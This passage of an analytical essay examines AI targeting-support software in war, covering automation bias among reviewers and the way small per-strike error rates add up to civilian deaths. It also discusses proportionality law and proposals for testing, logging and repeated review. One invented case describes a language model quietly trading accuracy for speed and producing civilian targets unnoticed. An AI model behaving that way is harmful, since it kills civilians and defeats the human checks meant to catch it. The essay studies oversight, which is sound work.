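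During busy periods, reviewers have less time for each nomination than the daily average suggests. If 500 of the 1,000 nominations arrive within four hours, ten reviewers have 4.8 minutes for each one. Tiredness can also affect reviewers' judgment. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, an experiment on detecting undersea threats, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. Software that pointed out possible targets did not improve participants' performance when they were alert, but when they used it, their detection did not get worse with fatigue.

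### When the reviewer sees only the machine's data

If 10 per cent of a program's nominations are wrong and reviewers miss 20 per cent of wrong nominations, planners could multiply the two rates to estimate that 2 per cent of the original list will be both wrong and approved. This estimate holds only if reviewers catch errors that come from the program's data as often as they catch other errors.

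In a hypothetical list of 1,000 nominations, 100 are errors. In 30 of them, the program misread good data, for example by labelling a truck as a launcher in a clear image. In the other 70, the data itself was wrong, for example because a phone had a new owner or a building had a new use. A reviewer who sees the same data can catch errors of the first kind, but the other 70 look consistent on the screen. If the reviewer catches 24 of the 30, or 80 per cent, 76 errors remain, which is 7.6 per cent of the original list. If the reviewer could catch 80 per cent of all 100 errors, only 2 per cent of the list would be errors that got through.

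Doubling the time for each check would help reviewers catch only the first kind of error. To catch the rest, they need evidence the program did not use, such as a newer image, a phone call to another office or a witness. An analyst's approval that adds no new evidence can even do harm, because the commander sees that both the software and the analyst support the target and feels more certain.

The two checks can also be linked because the machine's output influences the reviewer's thinking. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 difficult non-military items, of which an AI model had answered 46 correctly and 76 wrongly. One form of help from the model clearly improved people's accuracy on the items it had got right, but on those it had got wrong the improvement was only about five percentage points, which could be due to chance. When people saw the model's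 wrong answers on these items, they adopted them more than half the time.

This influence can continue after people stop using the software. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after the researchers took it away, apparently because they had learned its faulty way of classifying the images. Similarly, analysts whom an army trains on a program's output might overlook the same things the program does, even when they work from the original data.

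### From volunteers to trained staff

Civilian volunteers probably make more errors than people with military training would. In a study by Horowitz, Kahn and Samotin, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as similar civilians. This casts doubt on Horowitz and Kahn's earlier argument, made in 2023, that ordinary people were good substitutes for military staff in the aircraft task. They had seen no reason to expect the two groups to identify aircraft differently.

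Experience may also reduce automation bias. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested medical students and doctors on diagnosing ear infections. Its index of automation bias was 1.4 for students and 0.9 for doctors with at least 11 years of experience, where values above 1 mean that the AI misled people towards wrong diagnoses. The experienced doctors were also less likely to reject helpful advice. Experience may help military analysts less, because doctors often find out whether a diagnosis was right, while an analyst who approves a strike may never learn who was in the building. Holbrook and colleagues gave their participants no feedback for this reason.

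Youth or student status may not explain the high rates in the drone experiment either. The online participants averaged 42 years old, twice the age of the students, and changed their answers more often.

Training can also increase automation bias if it teaches people to trust the system, as it did for Patriot crews in 2003. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures could direct staff to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. Even officers with excellent judgement may not use it when they follow such a procedure. The cadets had no commander demanding more targets and faced no consequences for wrong answers.

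Some trained targeting staff would probably accept wrong advice too, because some cadets and doctors did as well as volunteers, though probably not at the same rates. The cadet experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system doesn't warn them. Some staff at Central Command reportedly believed that the software would warn them about outdated intelligence, which could lead to such errors. Measuring them would require watching experienced targeting staff work for weeks with a system that is usually right but sometimes fails to give a warning. No such experiment appears to be public.

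## Harm that adds up across strikes judged one at a time

Even experienced staff with enough time will approve some wrong targets. In a campaign of thousands of strikes, a low error rate can mean hundreds of civilian deaths, although the officer behind each strike may have acted reasonably. The law has a test for individual attacks, but no targeting rule clearly limits the total number of civilians killed across a campaign.

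### How the law judges an attack

The proportionality rule applies to each attack in advance. In *Deciding under algorithms*, a post on an ICRC blog, Geairon explains that the judgement depends on what people can reasonably anticipate when they decide.

In *Strategic Proportionality*, Lubell and Cohen (2020) take an "attack" to mean a whole operation, but not the whole war. Each attack can then be proportionate while civilian deaths across all of them add up to an intolerable number. They report that Israel has defended past operations in Gaza by claiming that if it can justify the civilian deaths in each operation, the law does not require it to assess the total.

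Earlier strikes still affect what a commander can reasonably expect. If investigators find that ten of the first 200 strikes hit the wrong people, the commander who approves the next one has to expect mistakes and take feasible precautions against them. Dorsey's *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (2026) argues that the law requires staff to compare the harm they predicted with the harm that followed, and to use the result in later decisions. This would make an army learn from its mistakes if somebody investigates them, but it would not set a limit on how many are acceptable.

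Several attacks can also cause harm that none of them would cause alone. Geairon discusses electrical substations that supply both military sites and hospitals. Suppose a hospital is connected to three substations and needs only one. Planners who separately assess three strikes on the same morning, one on each substation, could write in each file that the hospital will still have two other sources of power, but after all three strikes it would have none. Geairon thinks software that models a whole grid could reveal such effects, but warns that the data often omits improvised repairs and the informal routes by which people get supplies.

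### A test for the whole war

A separate body of law governs when states may use force. The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* notes universal agreement that self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. In principle, the proportionality requirement could limit the total harm of a war, but Lubell and Cohen explain that it rarely does. Many lawyers apply it only to the decision to start fighting, before anyone knows how many civilians will die, and it is doubtful whether it applies to civil wars.

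Lawyers also tend to confuse proportionality with necessity by asking only whether a state used more force than it needed. Lubell and Cohen give the example of a police officer whose only way to stop a traffic offender is to shoot. Shooting is necessary to stop the driver, but it is grossly disproportionate to the offence.

Under a proposed principle of "strategic proportionality", the overall harm expected from a war must not outweigh its legitimate strategic aims. The principle would bind all parties in every kind of armed conflict, including armed groups. Political leaders and the high command would be responsible for it, not soldiers or field commanders. They would weigh the harm against the aims at the start of the war and again at their regular meetings. They would also do so when approving new targeting policies, weapons that greatly change the potential harm, or new "target banks"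 (stocks of targets for future strikes). A program that expands a target bank from dozens of names to tens of thousands would seem to require such a reassessment.

Lubell and Cohen present this principle as "at least" a proposal for what the law should become. Their evidence that states already accept something like it is thin. They point out that the United States left Vietnam and Israel left Lebanon without winning, but both countries were also losing soldiers and may have left for that reason rather than to obey a rule. Governments often call another state's use of force "disproportionate" without saying which rule they mean. This suggests that they care about total harm, but it is weak evidence of what limit they would accept for themselves.

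The principle is also vague. Lubell and Cohen acknowledge that courts may find it hard to apply, but reply that the ordinary proportionality rule is subjective too and still helps to prevent extreme cases. Another worry is that a government fighting for survival could use that aim to excuse almost any number of deaths. Lubell and Cohen insist that each attack must still pass the ordinary test, so in theory their principle could only add a restriction.

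A proportionate total can still include many avoidable deaths, which is a further problem for targeting software. Suppose a war aim would justify 500 civilian deaths and an army kills 200 civilians by mistake. The campaign passes a test of overall proportionality even if a short check of each target would have saved 150 of them. The duty to take precautions deals with those 150 deaths better than that test does.

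### A thousand reasonable decisions

Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes, each with a 5 per cent chance that staff have wrongly identified the target. An officer who is 95 per cent sure may well be acting reasonably, particularly if the target is important. For the campaign as a whole, two formulas apply:

expected errors = strikes × error rate

chance of no errors = (1 − error rate)^strikes

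| Strikes | Expected errors | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 14 | 0.7 | 49% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 50 | About 1 in 20 billion trillion |

By the fourteenth strike, at least one mistake is more likely than not. After 1,000 strikes, the number of mistakes will usually be between about 37 and 63.

The expected number of mistakes is 50 whether or not they are related, but the other figures apply only if the mistakes are independent. If most mistakes come from one outdated database, the army might make none in three campaigns and 200 in the fourth. The average is still 50, but a commander who has seen only the first three campaigns will think the process is safe.

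Now suppose the army adopts software that halves the error rate and also lets it strike three times as often. The expected number of wrongly identified targets changes like this:

| | 1,000 strikes | 3,000 strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent wrong | 50 | 150 |
| 2.5 per cent wrong | 25 | 75 |

The army's errors rise from 50 to 75, although each strike is half as likely to be an error. To keep the total at 50 over 3,000 strikes, the software would need an error rate below 1.7 per cent. The army also hits 2,925 real targets instead of 950. If those extra hits end the war sooner, they could save more civilians than the 25 additional errors kill, but the table cannot show whether they do.

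### Deaths that nobody decides on

Staff who estimate the civilian harm from a strike usually assume the target is correctly identified and ask who is near it. If they find nobody, they may record an expected toll of zero. If they do this for all 1,000 strikes in a campaign, the estimated toll for the campaign is also zero. But if 50 of the targets are misidentified and each mistake kills four civilians, 200 civilians die. Anyone who knew the error rate could have predicted roughly that number, but nobody had to decide whether it was acceptable.

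Governments also accept predictable deaths when they raise speed limits, and most voters don't call that murder. But a transport ministry can see the expected death toll before it decides, and the people at risk can use the road and vote the government out, unlike people living under an air campaign. The comparison supports making somebody look at the expected death toll and decide, which is close to what Lubell and Cohen want from political leaders.

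The fifty mistakes are also hard to notice for the people approving the strikes. If 100 officers each approve ten of the strikes, about 60 of them will make no mistakes, 32 will make one, and only eight or nine will make more. Nearly all of them can truthfully say that they made no mistakes or were unlucky once. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which a group causes serious harm but each member contributes so little that blaming any of them seems unfair.

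Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, describe how responsibility for autonomous weapons is similarly spread among the people who design them, program them, set their parameters and operate them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that nobody could fairly be blamed if such a weapon committed a war crime. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, replies that existing moral ideas about war are enough to assign blame for wrongful killings by these weapons.

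Schieman's position is easier to defend for decision-support systems, because a named person approves each target. But that person is responsible for one decision, not for the error rate or the number of strikes. The officers who set the confidence threshold, the time allowed for checks and the daily quota have far more influence on whether there are 50 mistakes or 500. An inquiry that examines only the approvals may find that 1,000 decisions were reasonable and that nobody is to blame for the total number of mistakes.

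### Judgement and numbers

Dorsey's 2026 article is about how numbers affect commanders' judgement. She argues that armies have increasingly treated proportionality as something to calculate, and that AI speeds up a habit that goes back to the Vietnam War. US officials in that war used a statistical system to rate the security of villages, but the ratings did not reflect conditions on the ground because the inputs were subjective and staff manipulated the data. The military later developed methods for estimating civilian deaths, and then "non-combatant casualty cut-off values", which set the number of expected civilian deaths above which an officer needs a superior's approval.

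Cut-off values were supposed to send hard cases up the chain of command, not to define what was lawful. Dorsey thinks they also acted as an anchor, a first number that pulls later judgements towards it. If the cut-off is ten, a strike expected to kill eight civilians can look acceptable, when the officer should be asking how to avoid killing any. The Pentagon had dropped cut-off values from its doctrine by 2018, but Dorsey says they still influence its allies' practice.

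A cut-off for each strike also does not limit total harm, since officers can approve any number of strikes at the cut-off without referring any of them to a superior.

Dorsey also warns that people lose skills they stop using. She cites a medical study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI support, and expects the same to happen to commanders who repeatedly follow a program's recommendations.

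The argument is persuasive about cut-offs but could be taken too far, because nobody can see cumulative harm without counting. A commander who judged every strike thoughtfully but without numbers could still make 50 mistakes in 1,000 strikes and never know it. Dorsey herself wants staff to measure civilian harm the same way before and after a strike. Her objection applies much more to numbers that officers use to permit the next strike than to numbers that auditors use to check past ones.

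Researchers could test the anchoring claim fairly directly by giving officers identical cases with different cut-offs and seeing whether those with the higher cut-off approve more strikes. If they do, the cut-off is influencing a legal judgement that should depend only on the facts.

### Systematic killing

Renic and Schwarz make a broader moral argument against killing so systematic that classification and efficiency take over. They think it harms the victims by reducing them to members of a category, and the people who carry it out by weakening their sense of responsibility. They accept that all armies are systematic to some extent, and that the laws of war are themselves a system.

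Renic and Schwarz rely on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 identified three processes that weaken moral restraint: authorisation, routinisation and dehumanisation. In authorisation, people accept violence more readily because a legitimate authority approves it. In routinisation, the work becomes a series of small procedures, which leaves few occasions to ask whether it is right. In dehumanisation, people stop seeing the victims as human beings. Renic and Schwarz argue that a machine with a reputation for superior accuracy can also act as an authority.

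One of Renic and Schwarz's historical examples is the US "body count" in Vietnam, which rewarded units for how many enemies they killed and encouraged them to count almost anyone as an enemy. Another is the US drone programme, which officials first justified as killing confirmed senior terrorists and later used against much less important people. President Obama said afterwards that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy". Renic and Schwarz stress that they are not equating autonomous weapons with genocide.

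These examples show that systematic killing can get out of control, but they don't show that software makes this more likely. American soldiers in Vietnam inflated body counts without machine learning. Renic and Schwarz also write about weapons that select and attack targets themselves, whereas an analyst who reviews a recommendation can still stop and object, although the Israeli officer who described 20-second approvals made little use of that freedom.

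Their argument is easier to test as a prediction about the error rate. The table above assumes that the rate stays at 2.5 per cent when the number of strikes triples. If the software nominates 3,000 targets, 150 of them wrong, and reviewers catch half of the wrong ones, 75 errors remain. If routine makes the reviewers less attentive and they catch only a fifth, 120 remain, even though the software is just as accurate. Exercises with deliberately wrong nominations could show whether reviewers catch fewer of them late in a shift or on days with more targets. A fall in the catch rate would support Renic and Schwarz, though tiredness could produce the same result without any moral change.

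Renic and Schwarz also think it is wrong to select people for death through a process that cannot weigh their moral worth, even if it always selects the right people. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller replies that autonomous weapons only carry out rules that people have programmed and do not decide anything. Renic and Schwarz call this true but incomplete, since developers train these systems as well as program them. Schwarz and Renic (2025) responded to Heller again in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, written for a journal symposium.

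### Comparison with human error

It is unfair to compare AI with a perfect officer, because people kill the wrong targets without software too. The Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* takes this point from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues that humans are notoriously unreliable and that soldiers commit war crimes alarmingly often. Arkin expects machines to behave better because they do not get angry or frustrated. Even Sparrow concedes, in *Robots and Respect*, that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually admitted.

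The comparison is clearly right for a single strike. If an army will attack a compound anyway, the people nearby are safer with the process that makes fewer mistakes. In the table, this means comparing the two figures in the same column, where better software always halves the errors. Critics compare the top left figure with the bottom right one because they think the software causes the additional strikes. Both comparisons are correct, and which one to use depends on how many strikes the army would have made without the software.

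Good figures for human error are also scarce. CNA found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties from US operations in Afghanistan, so people make this mistake often enough to matter. But that figure is a share of casualties, not an error rate. Misidentification could cause half of an army's civilian casualties whether the army misidentified one target in ten or one in 1,000. To compare people with software, researchers need the number of wrong targets per strike for each.

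Renic and Schwarz accept that soldiers commit atrocities out of rage and fear, but reply that some of the worst killing in history was cold and orderly, so removing emotion would not necessarily make war more humane. This is a fair answer to Arkin's point about anger, but it doesn't answer the point about mistakes, because a tired analyst who takes a truck for a rocket launcher usually isn't acting out of anger.

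### Tools that look for civilians

Software can also search for reasons not to attack. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes such tools, which Palantir engineers demonstrated at an exhibition in Washington in 2025. One, the Collateral Concern Check, searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. It always uses the No Strike List, a worldwide list of certain civilian sites. Commanders choose the other data, the size of the area and the number of checks. Because the list can be out of date, they can add newer sources such as phone locations or recent photographs.

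Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a group that campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, thinks AI could help militaries harm fewer civilians. She suggests using it to predict more accurately how a weapon would damage civilian infrastructure, based on local building materials and terrain. Where commanders expect bystanders to die in most strikes, such tools could save more people than better target identification would.

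The evidence so far consists of demonstrations and opinions. Palantir does not appear to have published how many civilian sites the check finds or misses. The company demonstrated the check months before the strike on the school in Minab, but it does not appear to be publicly known whether staff ran it on that target.

Spink sees a conflict between the speed AI offers and the time needed to assess who lives near a target. David Deptula, a retired general who helped run the air war in Afghanistan and supports these protective tools, said he would not use them to stop a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. He expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day in a war with China. At 10,000 a day, an error rate of 0.5 per cent would mean 50 mistakes a day. Deptula thinks civilian harm would be less of an issue because important targets would be in bunkers away from civilians. But a Defense Department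 official told the magazine that the risk to civilians would be much higher in such a fast war, partly because Chinese jamming could send weapons off course. If Deptula is right about how commanders would behave, they would not use the protective tools in the kind of war where mistakes would add up fastest.

### Who chooses the number of strikes

A defender of the software can answer most of this by pointing out that commanders decide how often to attack, and that 3,000 recommendations don't oblige anyone to carry out 3,000 strikes. Deptula recalls that early in the Afghan war, the four-star general in charge had to approve every bomb, and that in 2015 planners could wait more than 45 days for approval of a target in Syria. He thinks such caution also does harm. The rules once led US forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and he asks how many people died as a result.

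The reply is right that commanders are responsible, but wrong to treat the number of strikes as independent of the software. The lowest of three limits determines how many strikes an army can make: how many its rules permit, how many its aircraft can fly and how many targets its staff can find. Suppose the rules permit 300 strikes a day, the aircraft can fly 200 and the staff can find 50 targets. Software that finds 500 targets a day would raise the number of strikes from 50 to 200. If the rules permitted only 20, the number would stay at 20 with or without the software.

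In Gaza, the supply of targets seems to have limited the number of strikes. Spink cites a Washington Post investigation that found Israel used AI to keep up the pace of its strikes after it had exhausted a target list compiled over years. In Somalia, the rules for strikes may have been the limit, since President Trump loosened them shortly before Maven arrived. The software could therefore have had a large effect in one war and little in the other.

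This defence also supports part of the critics' case. If commanders choose the volume of strikes, they should be able to say how many mistakes they expected and why they accepted them. Lubell and Cohen would place this duty on the high command and political leaders. Present law might never require them to calculate the expected number of mistakes.

### Measuring the rate and the volume

Knowing the error rate with and without the software, and how many strikes the army would have made without it, would resolve much of this dispute. Both are hard to estimate when new software and new rules arrive together. An army could learn more by giving the software to some units a few months before others, with all units under the same rules of engagement. If the first units make more strikes than the others with the same permissions and supply of aircraft, the software is probably the reason.

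Measuring the error rate would take many strikes, but a large air campaign produces more than enough. Investigators would need to examine about 900 strikes of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent. US forces struck more targets than that on the first day of the war with Iran.

Investigators would have to look equally hard for mistakes in strikes with and without the software. If they found every mistake made without it but only half of those made with it, a tool with no effect would appear to halve the error rate. They would also need to know which strikes involved the software. Geairon argues that nobody can review these decisions properly unless armies keep a record of how people interpreted the information and used it in the final decision.

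## Proposals to test and review the whole targeting process

Keeping such records is one of several proposals for examining how software, data and staff work together. US policy already requires some of what reformers want, at least for autonomous weapons.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains the main US rules on autonomous weapons. It requires testers to try these weapons under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and to look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. If developers later change a system, testers must make sure the change has not weakened its critical safety features.

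Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must confirm that a monitoring regime covers changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use". For the invented launcher program, such monitoring could cover the ageing building records and the order that shortened each check from ten minutes to four. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Weapons like Patriot, which defend a site against fast or massed attacks under a crew's supervision, are exempt from this review.

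It is unclear how far the directive covers decision-support software. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which seems to leave out a platform that only recommends targets. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that identifies potential targets, points them out to operators and ranks them, as long as an operator selects the target. If the Maven Smart System counts as part of a weapon, the directive requires the realistic tests but not the senior approval. If it counts as a separate product, the directive requires neither, although the Pentagon's 2024 manual on testing AI should still apply.

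The directive also focuses on preventing "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. In Minab, the missiles hit the building that officers had selected. A tester who read the definition literally might conclude that nothing had gone wrong, but a broader reading would cover the strike because nobody knew the building was a school.

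The Pentagon's operational test office sets standards for realistic testing and approves the test plans of major programmes. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. The directive's requirements stayed the same, so the office had fewer people to judge whether each programme met them.

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year afterwards, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised version appears to be public. CSIS also discusses treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would remove much of the doubt about decision-support software, because testers would have to examine both the programs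 and the links between them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours updating the existing definitions.

### How much a test without errors proves

Suppose testers run an entire targeting process, with its software, records and analysts, through n trials and find no errors. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence look for the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. For large n, this gives a simple rule:

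highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / number of trials without an error

| Trials without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors this would mean in 1,000 strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

If testers find one error in 3,000 trials, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. They would need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 1 in 1,000.

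Engineers can run an image model on 3,000 labelled pictures quickly, but each trial of the whole targeting process also takes an analyst's time. At 15 minutes each, 3,000 trials take 750 hours, or nearly ten working days for ten analysts. This is affordable for a platform as expensive as the Maven Smart System. Making the trials representative and independent is harder. Analysts who share a false belief about the software will tend to make the same mistakes, and people who know they are in an exercise may check more carefully than they would in a war.

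Testers can save time by planting errors. Suppose an audit finds that 2 per cent of the records in a database are out of date. Among 3,000 targets chosen at random, about 60 would have bad records, and testers would learn nothing from the other 2,940 about how staff handle bad records. Testers could instead mix 60 bad records into a few hundred good ones. If staff catch all 60, they would plausibly miss at most 3/60, or 5 per cent, of bad records. Since only 2 per cent of records are bad, at most about 1 target in 1,000 would have an out-of-date record and still be approved. This estimate depends on the accuracy of the audit and covers only the kinds of error that testers thought of planting.

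An exercise like this before the Minab strike might have shown what staff wrongly expected of the Maven Smart System, if testers had included buildings whose use had changed.

More tests of Patriot might not have helped, because the Army did not fix problems that earlier tests had revealed. A test protects people only if there is a pass mark and an official has to stop or restrict a system that fails. The directive requires officials to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability but contains no figures.

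### The number of possible combinations

A test result also applies only to the combination of component versions that testers used. Suppose a targeting process has five components: an image model, a map, a database, a weapons-planning program and a set of rules for checking targets. If each has three versions, there are 3⁵, or 243, possible combinations. Running 3,000 trials on each combination would take 729,000 trials, and a fourth version of one component would add 81 combinations.

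An army can test a well-chosen set of 11 combinations instead of all of them and still include every pairing of versions from any two components. These tests would reveal a map that drops the confidence scores from one particular model. They could miss a problem that arises only from three conditions together, such as the missing score, the old record and the four-minute limit in the launcher example.

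Alternatively, the army could test only the combination it uses and ban changes until testers have tried the new combination. A ban can stop engineers from replacing a model, but it cannot stop building records from going out of date or an enemy from changing its camouflage. A strict ban would also have forced the 18th Airborne Corps to keep using its old models when it received better ones overnight to find Russian vehicles in Ukraine.

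### Repeating the legal assessment

Some faults will therefore appear only in use. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper for the Asser Institute in The Hague, Kwik (2025) accepts this and looks for ways to stop a failure from happening again.

Kwik imagines a case in which a language model helps officers to analyse targets. Under pressure, the officers write hurried prompts, and the model responds by prioritising speed over accuracy. It had worked well in tests, so nobody notices until a month later, when a human rights group reports that many of the approved targets were civilian. A rule requiring a new review after every modification would not have helped, because the model had behaved this way from the start and nobody had modified it. The debate about which changes to a system are "material" mostly overlooks cases like this, where only people's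 knowledge of the system changes.

His proposal amounts to a cycle:

1. Reviewers give a provisional approval based on what they can reasonably know at the time.
2. Units investigate how their attacks affected civilians, and the software records its own inputs and outputs where possible.
3. Units report errors to one another, to their superiors and to the legal reviewers.
4. Commanders take precautions immediately, without waiting for engineers to find the exact cause.
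5. Reviewers confirm, restrict or withdraw the approval.

Kwik thinks precautions should be broad while the cause is uncertain. In his other invented case, drones attack civilians because a regional clothing pattern, seen from a certain angle, confuses the software. A commander who knows only that the victims were local civilians could ground the drones, or use them only where no local civilians are present. Kwik would not accept merely checking that nobody nearby is wearing such clothes, because the commander would be relying on a guess that is partly right but has no evidence behind it.

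Sharing reports between units can make faults much easier to detect. Suppose a fault causes one wrong strike in 50, and ten units carry out 20 strikes each. A single unit has about a 6 per cent chance of seeing the fault twice or more, so its commander will probably dismiss one wrong strike as bad luck. If all ten units investigate their strikes and pool the results, the chance of finding at least two cases is about 91 per cent.

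This proposal would have been most useful for Patriot. Units could have shared the report of false missile tracks from Jordan, and they had ten days to learn from the loss of the Tornado before the F/A-18 was lost. In Minab, lessons from earlier strikes would have come too late, since the school was hit on the first day of the war. But a working reporting system might have passed the analysts' 2019 remarks to the planners.

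Kwik assumes that armies act in good faith and want to correct their mistakes. A reporting cycle adds little when commanders already know the error rate and have decided to accept it. The army reportedly knew from its own check that Lavender was only 90 per cent accurate, and let officers adopt its lists anyway.

Tracking civilian harm after every strike can take surveillance drones away from other missions, and poorer states may not be able to afford a permanent review system. Kwik expects a formal new review to take more than a month, so he wants field commanders to act first. He cites research by Hathaway and Khan, who found that US assessments after strikes are often slow and incomplete and mostly examine whether the strike achieved its military purpose.

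The law also does not clearly require any of this. Kwik finds it hard to read Article 36 as requiring states to keep reviewing a weapon after they adopt it, and he presents his framework as best practice. A more troubling objection is that civilians may have to die before an army discovers the fault. Kwik replies that some first accidents are unavoidable even after proper testing. This is a reasonable reply for an army that has done the testing, but other armies could use it as an excuse not to test.

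### Adding legal requirements from the start

Assaad and Dorsey want armies to deal with legal duties long before the first strike. They simplify a framework from a research group of the IEEE, an engineering association, into four stages. The last column below applies their proposals to the Maven Smart System:

| Stage | What Assaad and Dorsey propose | What this could have meant for Maven |
|---|---|---|
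| Plan | Identify the legal duties early | Decide who must check that a target's record is current |
| Design | Require outputs that people can explain and audit | Show the source and age of each record |
| Develop | Test technical reliability and compliance with the law | Plant outdated records in exercises |
| Deploy | Train operators in the technology and in their legal responsibility | Teach staff what the software does not check |

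The proposals would also make companies demonstrate compliance before a government buys their product. For Maven, this might have revealed the misunderstanding over who had to check the intelligence, and officials could then have assigned the job. For Lavender, early planning could have forced the army to define "Hamas operative" before anyone labelled the training data, which might have protected civil defence workers. But it would not have changed the number of civilian deaths that commanders permitted.

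The proposal does not specify how many trials are enough, what error rate is acceptable, or who can stop a project. Assaad and Dorsey also doubt that engineers can build safeguards for proportionality into software, so commanders would still have to judge proportionality themselves.

Some people in the field object that traditional engineering methods no longer suit AI. Assaad and Dorsey agree that the tests need to change, but they maintain that developers still need them. A company can release an unfinished shopping app and fix it later at little risk to anyone, but a mistake in targeting software can kill people before developers fix it.

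Their demand for explainable models is less convincing as a general remedy. They consider models whose reasoning nobody can examine unsuitable for military decisions, which could exclude some of the most accurate image models. An explanation also does not help if the underlying facts are wrong. In Minab, for example, a platform could have correctly explained its recommendation by citing a database entry for a naval facility near the Strait of Hormuz.

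### Predicting a model's errors in the field

Even a well-tested model will be more reliable in some conditions than in others, and commanders need to know which. In the CSIS report *Artificial Intelligence And War*, Kuntz (2025) finds no sign of department-wide measures that could show this. Some Pentagon programmes have excellent measures of their own, but these do not help someone in a command centre compare or combine several systems. Kuntz traces most errors to flaws in the training data, the way the algorithm works, or the user's interpretation of its output.

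A very simple prediction tool would record a model's accuracy in each set of conditions and combine these figures with a forecast of the conditions, such as how many of tomorrow's images will show snow. It could not predict the model's accuracy in conditions where nobody has measured it, such as a new camera angle.

Kuntz proposes that two groups compete to develop better tools. One would be selected senior commanders, including those responsible for special operations, the Indo-Pacific and Europe, and the other would be a reorganised Pentagon AI office. The commanders would receive money and authority to buy AI and small drones, and would test new ways of fighting in wargames that record a lot of data. After a few years, the defense secretary would choose the most useful tools for the whole department.

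Competition may produce better tools than a committee would, but in the meantime two commands could measure the same model differently and reach incompatible conclusions. Commanders would also assess systems they had chosen and wanted to use.

Prediction tools would have been most useful for Maven's image recognition. They could have warned users about snow in Ukraine before the corps relied on unsuitable models. Such warnings can be hard to produce. The experimental Air Force model's confidence scores stayed high when it was mostly wrong, so a useful tool would need a way to recognise unfamiliar images without relying on those scores. For Patriot, planners could have calculated from the expected number of friendly aircraft that even rare false alarms would be dangerous. In Minab, as far as anyone outside the Pentagon knows, no image model made a mistake that a prediction tool could have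 caught in advance.

### Linking software records to strikes

Predictions improve only if someone compares them with what happened. Kwik suggests that design standards could require military AI to log every input and output, much like a flight recorder. The log could also reduce the risk that people involved in a mistake agree on a convenient account of it.

To be useful in investigating a strike, the log would have to show the software's output, which version of the model was running, how old the data was, what appeared on the officer's screen, how long the officer looked at it and what the officer decided. A reference number should link the entry to the strike and to any later report of civilian harm. Armies should also keep a record of rejected recommendations. Without it, an investigator cannot tell whether an officer who approved 500 targets rejected 200 others or none.

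Computers can record most of this easily, but finding out who died in a destroyed building takes investigators, witnesses and time. Officers who know the software is timing them may also leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. Because armies would probably classify the logs, the public would benefit only if legislators or independent inspectors had access.

The Pentagon already requires something similar from software developers. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since 8 September 2026, teams using AI have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. These records cover how software is developed, so they would not show whether a particular strike began with an AI recommendation.

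A log could have shown whether Maven had marked the car beside Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the student who died near al-Qaim in 2024, though it would not have saved him. Two years later, Central Command could not say whether Maven had marked the car. In Gaza, logs could show whether officers really spent 20 seconds on each name. Logs could also prevent later deaths, but only if commanders could read them during the campaign, which they could not do with the interviews from the Minab inquiry.

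### The Pentagon's argument for speed

All these proposals would take time, and the Pentagon increasingly treats delay as a danger too. In a September 2026 memo on defences against drones, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and officials are to grant interim approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.

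This argument is fairly strong for drone defences, because unprotected soldiers may die while officials complete paperwork, and because these systems mainly attack machines. It is weaker for planned attacks on buildings, since a building that has stood for years will usually still be there after another day of checking.

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of US targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, which says the speed of future wars and the progress of adversaries may require fully autonomous systems. It describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", as quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and has new material on reducing civilian harm. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical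 operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That statement is compatible with the doctrine because the official was describing present systems and the doctrine is about possible future ones.

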